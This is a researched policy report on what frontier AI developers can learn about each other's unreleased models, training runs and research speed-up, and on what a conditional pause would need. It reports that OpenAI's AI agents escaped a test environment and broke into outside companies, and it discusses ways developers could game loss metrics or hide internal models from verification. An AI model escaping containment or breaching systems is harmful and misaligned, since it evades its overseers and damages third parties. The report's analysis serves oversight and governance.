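# What frontier AI companies can see of each other, and what a conditional pause would need

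## What a conditional pause is and what its members would need to know

A conditional pause is a commitment by an AI company to stop or slow stated work for as long as named rivals do the same. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States, and Chinese developers trail them. Frontier developers train their models in long runs on large clusters of chips, have their own staff try them out, and sell them to customers later or not at all. So at any moment a developer may have an unreleased model, which may already be in use inside the company but is not available to customers.

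Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. AI companies took up the idea in 2026, when developers began to report that AI was doing much of the work of building AI. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production. The essay ends with something close to a conditional promise. Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

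"Expects" signals a weak commitment, and not everyone took the offer seriously. Fortune (2026) considered it unlikely that rivals would agree while three of the main developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, disputed the premise that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Even developers who all wanted such a pause would need to know what the others were doing. They learn about one another through published material, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, tests of each other's models, government testing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and staff who change employer. How useful these channels are to a member of a pause depends on what that member has to decide.

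### Between a one-sided pause and a ban

A company can pause alone immediately, without knowing anything about its rivals. OpenAI paused its model training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That autumn Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one developer does little beyond changing who the front-runner is.

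Under a legal ban, a government orders every developer in its jurisdiction to stop and punishes those that continue. The government has to monitor them all, so the companies don't need to monitor each other. But the ban doesn't apply to developers in other countries, so the government still has to deal with what they are doing.

A conditional pause protects each member from losing its place to the others, which a one-sided pause cannot do. It needs no statute, but members must be able to see whether the others are pausing too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none of them could be confident the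 others would follow.

### Three decisions

A developer deciding whether to start a pause needs to know where its rivals stand that day. If it stops while a rival holds a much stronger unreleased model, it will stay behind, so it needs to know about the rival's best model, released or not. It also needs to know about large training runs already under way, because a run that finishes a week into the pause would give the rival a new model. Another thing it needs to know is the rival's research speed-up, meaning how much faster the rival's AI research goes because AI systems do part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company with a speed-up of two loses less progress with each month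 of pause than a company with a speed-up of five. If a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone may end up less safe, so a careful developer will also want to know what safeguards the others have before it gives up a lead.

Once the pause is running, each member has to judge whether the others are keeping to it. It needs to know whether a rival has a large training run going, how the rival is using its computing power, and whether the rival's researchers are using their newest model to build the next one. These activities are hard to see. Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs are general-purpose, and that whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. The company also separates detecting a breach from verifying that none has happened, and regards even detection, the lower standard, as much harder here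 than with other technologies. How sure a member must be of the others' compliance to stay in the pause depends on what it stands to lose, which one can quantify.

A pause can end because it worked or because a member broke it. If it worked, members need to know whether their rivals' safeguards have caught up, because a fix at one laboratory doesn't make another laboratory's model safe. If members suspect a breach, a false suspicion does as much damage as a true one, because a member that wrongly believes a rival has restarted will restart too, and the rival will see it. In both cases, a developer could keep to every term while gathering chips and planning runs to start as soon as the pause ends, so each developer's strongest unreleased model, available computing power and research speed-up matter again at that point.

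### Five tests of a channel

A channel can carry a great deal of information and still be no help with these decisions. It can fall short in five respects.

- *Reach.* Does the channel cover unreleased models and internal research? A company that puts test questions to a rival's public model learns nothing about the stronger one that only the rival's staff can use.
- *Subject.* Does the information bear on pace? How reliably a model refuses to help with a cyberattack is a fact about safeguards. It gives no clue to when the next model will arrive.
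- *Freshness.* How old is the news? Suppose the members promise to keep each new model away from research for 60 days. A quarterly report can reach them after the promise has run out.
- *Reliability.* Would anyone catch a false or partial picture? Anthropic's figure for the code Claude writes is above 80% if one counts only production code, while its leaders have spoken of 90% or more with scripts and experiments included. Both can be right. A rival that has one figure and no view of the counting cannot tell a cautious number from a flattering one.
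- *Use.* Does the information get to the rival, and may the rival act on it? An evaluator may know exactly what a developer is training and have signed a contract not to pass it on.

The more an outsider can see inside a company, the more the company will insist that the outsider keep the information confidential, which limits how it can be used.

### "Coordinated Pausing"

The most developed proposal dates from 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published "Coordinated Pausing". Their scheme has a test result as its trigger. As Felstead sets it out, it runs as follows:

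1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the parties have defined.

The third step requires companies to share information with each other. The developer whose model failed must disclose the failure, and the others must then learn enough about that model to recognise which of their own are "similar". That could mean learning about its size, training or skills, which are the things developers are least willing to share. The five steps also include a trigger and a condition for restarting, but by themselves they provide no way to tell whether a developer that received notice has stopped.

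The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who calls the pause, and that determines what a member must be able to see.

| Version | Who calls the pause | What a member would have to see | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Rivals' failed tests, so far as rivals announce them | Low: there is no agreement |
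| By agreement | The developers, on terms they fix beforehand | That every rival runs the tests, reports each failure and then stops | High: a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
| Shared auditor | One auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | The auditor's verdicts, and enough of its access to trust them | Middling: one firm's failure still holds back another's product |
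| By law | The state, at thresholds written into statute | That the state enforces the rule on everyone | Largely gone |

A voluntary pause requires members to know the least about each other, but a developer that pauses after its own failure has no assurance that others would do the same. A pause by agreement requires the most knowledge, since every member has to check every other. A shared auditor could do that checking for all of them, which is why evaluators who already work inside several companies are an attractive option. Under a statute, members could stop monitoring each other domestically, though they would still worry about developers abroad.

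The last column of the table matters because American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and courts normally don't consider its benefits. A joint pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead points out that the commitment, notice, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also evidence that an unlawful agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. Felstead allows that a court might see catastrophic risk differently, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and triple damages. He thinks a statute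 is the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who reprinted and backed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this restraint made such a broad list possible.

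The text contains little about how to check on rivals. The signatories admit that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier, and they propose to build on existing work to monitor model releases. But releases are the part of a developer's work that everyone can already see. The signatories were worried about the automation of research, which happens inside the company before any release and whether or not one follows.

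Some signatories went further in their own comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted domestic transparency first, covering frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards. That is close to the full list of facts a member of a pause would need. Wolfe added that transparency alone would not resolve an international race and that countries would need to be able to verify each other's conduct. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, signed but warned of antitrust problems.

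Senior people signed the letter, but support varied across companies. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to a rough tally that Mowshowitz reprints, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. SpaceXAI was notably absent, which is a problem for any later pact because its members could fall behind even a single frontier developer that stayed out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI was more guarded, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman nonetheless told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, Axios reported.

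Objections came from opposite directions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He thought the security measures and oversight that the signatories hoped to buy time for would be of little use once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. Mowshowitz noted that others called any groundwork for a deal "international tyranny" or attributed the statement to the profit motive. Axios described the economic and geopolitical case against slowing down: roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and US developers and policymakers fear that a slowdown by one side would give China the lead.

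### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei, who had earlier asked for tools, proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

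Amodei's answer to the question of how to check on rivals is the evaluators, whom he calls "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments" and compares to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the other companies. He is more guarded about the second step, because some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also insists that pacing does not mean halting training.

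Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that all four of the biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such an endorsement commits a company to little, however. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that any of these companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but that the proposals relied on mutual collaboration because competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which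 are all arrangements within each company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines legislation. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block both releases and internal training. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first "perhaps 60 to 90 days", during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

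This is a legal duty, not a conditional pause, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is in tension with what his company wrote in June. The two positions are compatible if one takes June's offer as hypothetical, describing a world with verification that does not yet exist. But a rival could reasonably be unsure what Anthropic would do if offered a pact.

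Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times attributed the difference between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure; Amodei said that the period might grow. In the scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised his earlier comparison of Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, saying that 85 would have been fairer than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should leave states and courts free to go further, but called even Anthropic's safety standard, which Amodei hopes others will copy, "woefully inadequate".

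The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pre-training would gain two or three days, because other research would continue. These are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on an assumption Lifland calls generous, that the rule applies to every incremental improvement.

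A rival would also have trouble checking that assumption. To know whether a developer was keeping to a waiting period, an outsider would need to know when training ended, whether the new model was "significantly" better than the last, and what the company's researchers had used it for since. All three concern a model that nobody outside the company may have heard of. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that a developer may spend on AI research. An inspector could then count chips and hours, but would still have to distinguish research from the chips' other uses.

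## What rivals learn from published material and outside measurement

A frontier developer that wants to know about a rival starts with public documents. Companies usually issue a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and risks. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the dangers from their models are under control. These reports sometimes cover models that only the company's own staff can use. Outside groups grade these disclosures, test released models and estimate how much power data centres draw.

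### What system cards reveal about research speed-up

For a rival, the valuable part of a system card is the section on AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it. Four of the 18 who answered thought it could. Staff also estimated how much AI had raised their output, and the geometric mean of their answers was a fourfold increase. Anthropic advised considerable caution about that figure.

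A fourfold gain in output per person need not make research four times faster, because someone who writes code in a quarter of the time still has to wait for experiments to run. Staff may also misjudge their own gains. Other estimates from the period were much lower. In August the AI Futures Project compared the survey with a METR study that found a gain of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A private estimate for AI research labour as a whole was 1.7. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, settled on a factor of two for coding.

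Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it. If it grew with the sixth root, output would rise by 41%.

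So a rival that had read everything published could defend any estimate of the speed-up from slightly above one to four times. That range is too wide for deciding whether to start a pause, since pausing for a month could mean giving up anywhere from just over one month to four months of progress at the old pace.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies using published documents, press reports and a questionnaire. Seven experts grade the companies in six domains, though not every expert grades every domain. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI (now SpaceXAI) received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-.

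These grades are of little use to a rival. The domain's ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and intended behaviour, has signed the European Union's code of practice, reports serious incidents, and answered the Institute's own questionnaire. None of the ten concerns training runs, computing power or research speed-up, which members of a pause would want to see, so Anthropic could keep its B+ while hiding all three.

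Some of the panel's remarks in other domains are more helpful. xAI's evaluations contain no data on AI research ability, so a rival has no equivalent of the Mythos survey for that company. OpenAI led in risk assessment, but the Institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before a model goes into broad internal use. If the assessment comes afterwards, OpenAI's staff may have had a model for some time before there is anything to publish about it. Five of the nine companies returned the questionnaire, which had three questions on internal deployment, and for the first time xAI was not among them.

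The Institute acknowledges that the Index's main weakness is that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume their official reports are true. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds, and that some now attach conditions about competitors. A company whose restraint depends on its competitors needs to know more about them than the Index can provide.

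### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released data much closer to what a rival would want. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross them until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that.

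During pre-training a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. For a test text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's post is the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of 37% on geometric average. The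 probability rises only to 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

Raschka (2026) noted in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart includes models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, as well as one internal model. OpenAI measured all the models on the same test text, which it took from its own code and kept out of training.

#### METR's calculation

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's figures against the models' release dates and fits a line with one bend. The fit excludes the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires more computing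 power than the last, so one would have expected a slowdown.

The data do show a bend, but the two slopes are less certain than their decimals suggest. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole slow period, so the "slow rate" averages one early step and a long plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz similarly observed that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also passed on doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test text is small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that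 the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

The cause of the bend matters more to a rival. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pre-training for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had two years of improvements to apply and plenty of unused computing power, and its pace should drop once it has caught up. The dates fit, since five or six months seem to separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders put the largest training runs at three to four months. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models had begun to speed up its research. gw presents catching up as the null hypothesis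 that other explanations have to beat, which seems fair.

Capability tests show no matching bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that this is because models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which a measure of single predictions cannot detect. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

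#### What a rival could infer

A rival could learn three things from the post with fair confidence. First, OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pre-training) were stagnant until the end of 2025 and have since improved quickly. Second, OpenAI has an internal base model clearly better than the one behind GPT-6.2, the sort of fact about an unreleased model that companies normally keep to themselves. Third, the rival could make a rough forecast. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will get from 0.76 to the window Pachocki singles out in about five to six months. It will take longer if gw is right.

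A rival could not tell from OpenAI's loss curve whether it was ahead or behind, because it did not have OpenAI's test text. Twelve days later, Anthropic responded "in kind" with its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). This was the most generous exchange of data between the two companies so far, and neither could tell from it whose base model was better.

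The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan stressed that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, gives o3 a similar score of 147. The best models gained about 15 points a year on that index between August 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress, which a developer could make without any change in its published loss.

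The post also leaves out when the internal model finished training, what OpenAI's researchers use it for, and when the next large run begins. A participant in a pause would need to know all three.

#### Whether companies could fake it

Pachocki conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that losses are hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this is easy to fix, since a third party could build one test set for everyone. They worry more about cheating. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and some honest changes in training method would also distort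 the loss. They conclude that outsiders must either trust the companies or send in auditors to read the training code and data.

They also point out that a company under a limit on loss can keep discovering better training methods and save them for later. Its published loss would stay flat, and it could then advance very quickly once the limit ended. A rival deciding whether to end a pause would most want to know about these unused methods, but couldn't learn about them from the published loss.

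### Data centres and one developer's speed-up

Rivals can learn about a company's computing capacity without relying on what it publishes about its models. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and other public records. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimates that the biggest one operating that September, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Rivals can use such estimates to work out the most training a developer could do at one site. They can also get early warning of new capacity, because a site takes many months to build.

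Outside measurement tells a rival very little about how a developer uses its computing power. A data centre that switches from training a model to serving customers may draw about as much power as before, so a pause might not be visible from above. Developers also rent capacity in buildings they share with others, and they get more out of the same power every year. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, would rather use loss than computing power as a measure for pacing, because a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same computing.

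A member of a pause would most like to know how much AI is speeding up a rival's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimates this for Anthropic. It starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled (METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible) and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these it derives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures gives 1.2 and 2.4.

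That is narrower than the range from slightly above one to four that the system card and staff surveys allow, but it rests on METR's guess about causes. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes that guess in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments that opened that year. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-time benefit from the same kind of training a year later. The public scores are consistent with both this explanation and METR's. If AI accounted for 20% of the doubling instead of 80%, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.15, and Anthropic would lose much less from a pause than the headline figure implies.

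Other outsiders tried to learn more from METR's chart. METR could publish almost none of the underlying data, and it labelled Anthropic's internal models only by number. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these models shared dates with public models and took them to be different versions of the same base models. The internal and public versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace. A competitor's analysts could make the same comparison, and would probably do it better because they have experience of training models. But dprkay also found that the data were fit quite well by a single jump with Mythos followed by a 63% faster pace, which would be a smaller change of pace than METR's doubling.

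The AI Futures Project had followed public evidence on this question for years. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, everyone who wrote the project's update expected it in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. That one report based on inside data moved well-informed readers so far suggests the public record had left out a great deal.

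### The five tests

Published material easily passes the test of use, because anyone may read it and act on it, and no contract forbids sharing it. It does worse on the other four tests.

| Source | Reach | Subject | Freshness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Occasionally a model without a general release | A little, through staff surveys | Companies issue them after internal use has begun | Nobody outside can check the surveys |
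| Safety Index | Three survey questions on internal deployment | Hardly at all | At least four weeks old on publication | The Institute takes companies at their word |
| OpenAI's loss record | One internal model | Yes, for pre-training only | Nine months late on the February bend | Only OpenAI has the test text |
| Data-centre power | Total capacity, whatever its use | As a ceiling | Early for construction, poor for use | Good for buildings, poor for what goes on inside |
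| Speed-up estimate by Lifland and colleagues | Yes, through METR | Yes, directly | Soon after METR's report | METR saw the data, but readers cannot |

Only a small share of this information concerns unreleased models. It consists of one point on OpenAI's chart, the end of Anthropic's curve, the survey on Mythos Preview and a few numbered models in METR's report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI contribute none of it.

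The age of the information is the more serious problem for a pause already under way. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but outsiders did not find out until 22 November. If the developers had been under a 60-day waiting period, it could have run four times before a rival saw the change.

An omission would be very hard to catch. If OpenAI left a second, stronger internal model off the chart, the chart would still look complete, because nobody outside the company knows how many internal models there are. A later release could expose the gap, since rivals could test the model and question why it was much stronger than the published loss suggested. But OpenAI could credit reinforcement learning for the gain, and the case of o3 makes that explanation credible. Former staff might know otherwise, and governments receive some confidential filings that rivals never see. To keep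 a breach of the pause out of the public record, a company would only have to stop publishing, as most of its competitors already have.

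## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Companies can also share information privately. The main body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety and security of frontier AI and is supported by the largest American developers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. From the start, one of its tasks was to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks.

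In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member of the Frontier Model Forum had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". The members had needed twenty months to agree on what to share, and their experts and lawyers spent much of that time defining its scope and working out legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum gave briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum made sure that the responsible researchers at other companies heard about them.

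The agreement covers only those six companies. SpaceXAI is outside it, despite its enormous computing capacity, and so are Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and all the Chinese developers. In February 2026 the Forum planned to test sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

### Three kinds of information

Members may share information of three kinds:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model or its safeguards. Jailbreaks are one example. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model will learn from.
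- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might pass on who was behind an attack, how they got in, or the technical traces by which other companies could recognise them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities of frontier models that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are abilities that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and "model autonomy".

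A company could share everything it knew about vulnerabilities and threats without revealing anything about its next model. Sharing information about capabilities of concern could reveal something, because these include what the company's own models can do, and the Forum's description doesn't limit them to released models.

It is unclear whether a member could report its research speed-up as "model autonomy", because the Forum has not publicly defined the term. AI developers generally use it for a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help, and AI research is one of the tasks that worry them most. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also includes autonomous action and loss of control among its concerns. A member could therefore reasonably tell the others, under that term, that its unreleased model had planned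 and run a series of machine-learning experiments unaided.

The speed-up itself fits this category less well because it depends on the company as well as the model. Two companies with identical models could have quite different speed-ups if they ran different numbers of copies, had different numbers of chips to spare for experiments, or had researchers who worked differently. A member could share everything this category covers by reporting what its model can do, without disclosing how much faster its research had become. The other members could try to estimate the speed-up themselves, but they would have the same trouble as readers of Anthropic's staff survey.

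A broad reading of "capability advances" might still cover the figure. However, the Forum has always described the agreement as narrow, and the risks it names first are weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. The resources it has built on the agreement deal with cyber and biological risks, and it has reported none on autonomy.

### Nine permitted uses

The agreement also restricts how a company may use information from another member. The Forum listed the permitted uses in its May 2026 brief, noting for most of them that they are for safety and security only.

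| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | Could it cover a decision to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers | No |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety-specific practices, for example by generating training data to close a known safety gap | Only if a delay counts as such a practice |
| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Only as part of a plan for an incident |
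| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including attacks by its own staff | Indirectly, if its own model then fails |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | No |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development | Hardly |
| Safety guidance development | Shape internal policies, governance and compliance procedures directly related to safety | Perhaps |
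| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | No |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | No |

Suppose company A tells the other members that its unreleased model can do a week of AI research without help. Company B is due to start a large training run next month. Is B allowed to use this information to decide whether to postpone the run?

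Company B may pause in response to company A's news if it does so indirectly. B can design a similar test and run it on its own model. If it finds the same ability, it can stop because its own safety policy requires it to. B would then have used A's news for an evaluation and based its decision on its own result. This is close to what "Coordinated Pausing" asks of developers that are notified of a failed test.

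If B takes the news as a warning about models of that size and postpones without running a test, it has to rely on the entry about safety guidance. An internal policy of waiting whenever another member reports a dangerous ability would arguably be "directly related to AI safety and security", but a cautious lawyer might call a training schedule a business plan. Both readings are tenable, and an outsider cannot tell which is right without the full text of the agreement.

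But if B were considering a conditional pause, it would want to use A's news in a third way, to learn how far ahead A is, because that determines what B would lose by stopping. None of the nine uses covers this. B's motive may be safety, but it would be treating A's news as competitive intelligence, and it could just as well respond to the same news by hurrying. A would be foolish to share the news without some protection against that.

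The information may also go to the wrong people. The Forum says it brings together the teams who build technical solutions to these risks, so the people who hear about A's model are likely to be safety and security staff, but the chief executive and the board decide whether to pause. If the staff pass the information up for that decision, they may break the agreement. If they don't, B's leaders will decide without knowing something their own employees know. Limits on how the information is used would also be hard to enforce, since a researcher who has heard about A's model will still know about it at the next planning meeting.

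### What members have exchanged

Little is public about what Frontier Model Forum members have shared with each other. In February 2026 the Forum reported, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported using the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are questions that could come from a biologist or security engineer doing legitimate work or from an attacker. In May it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

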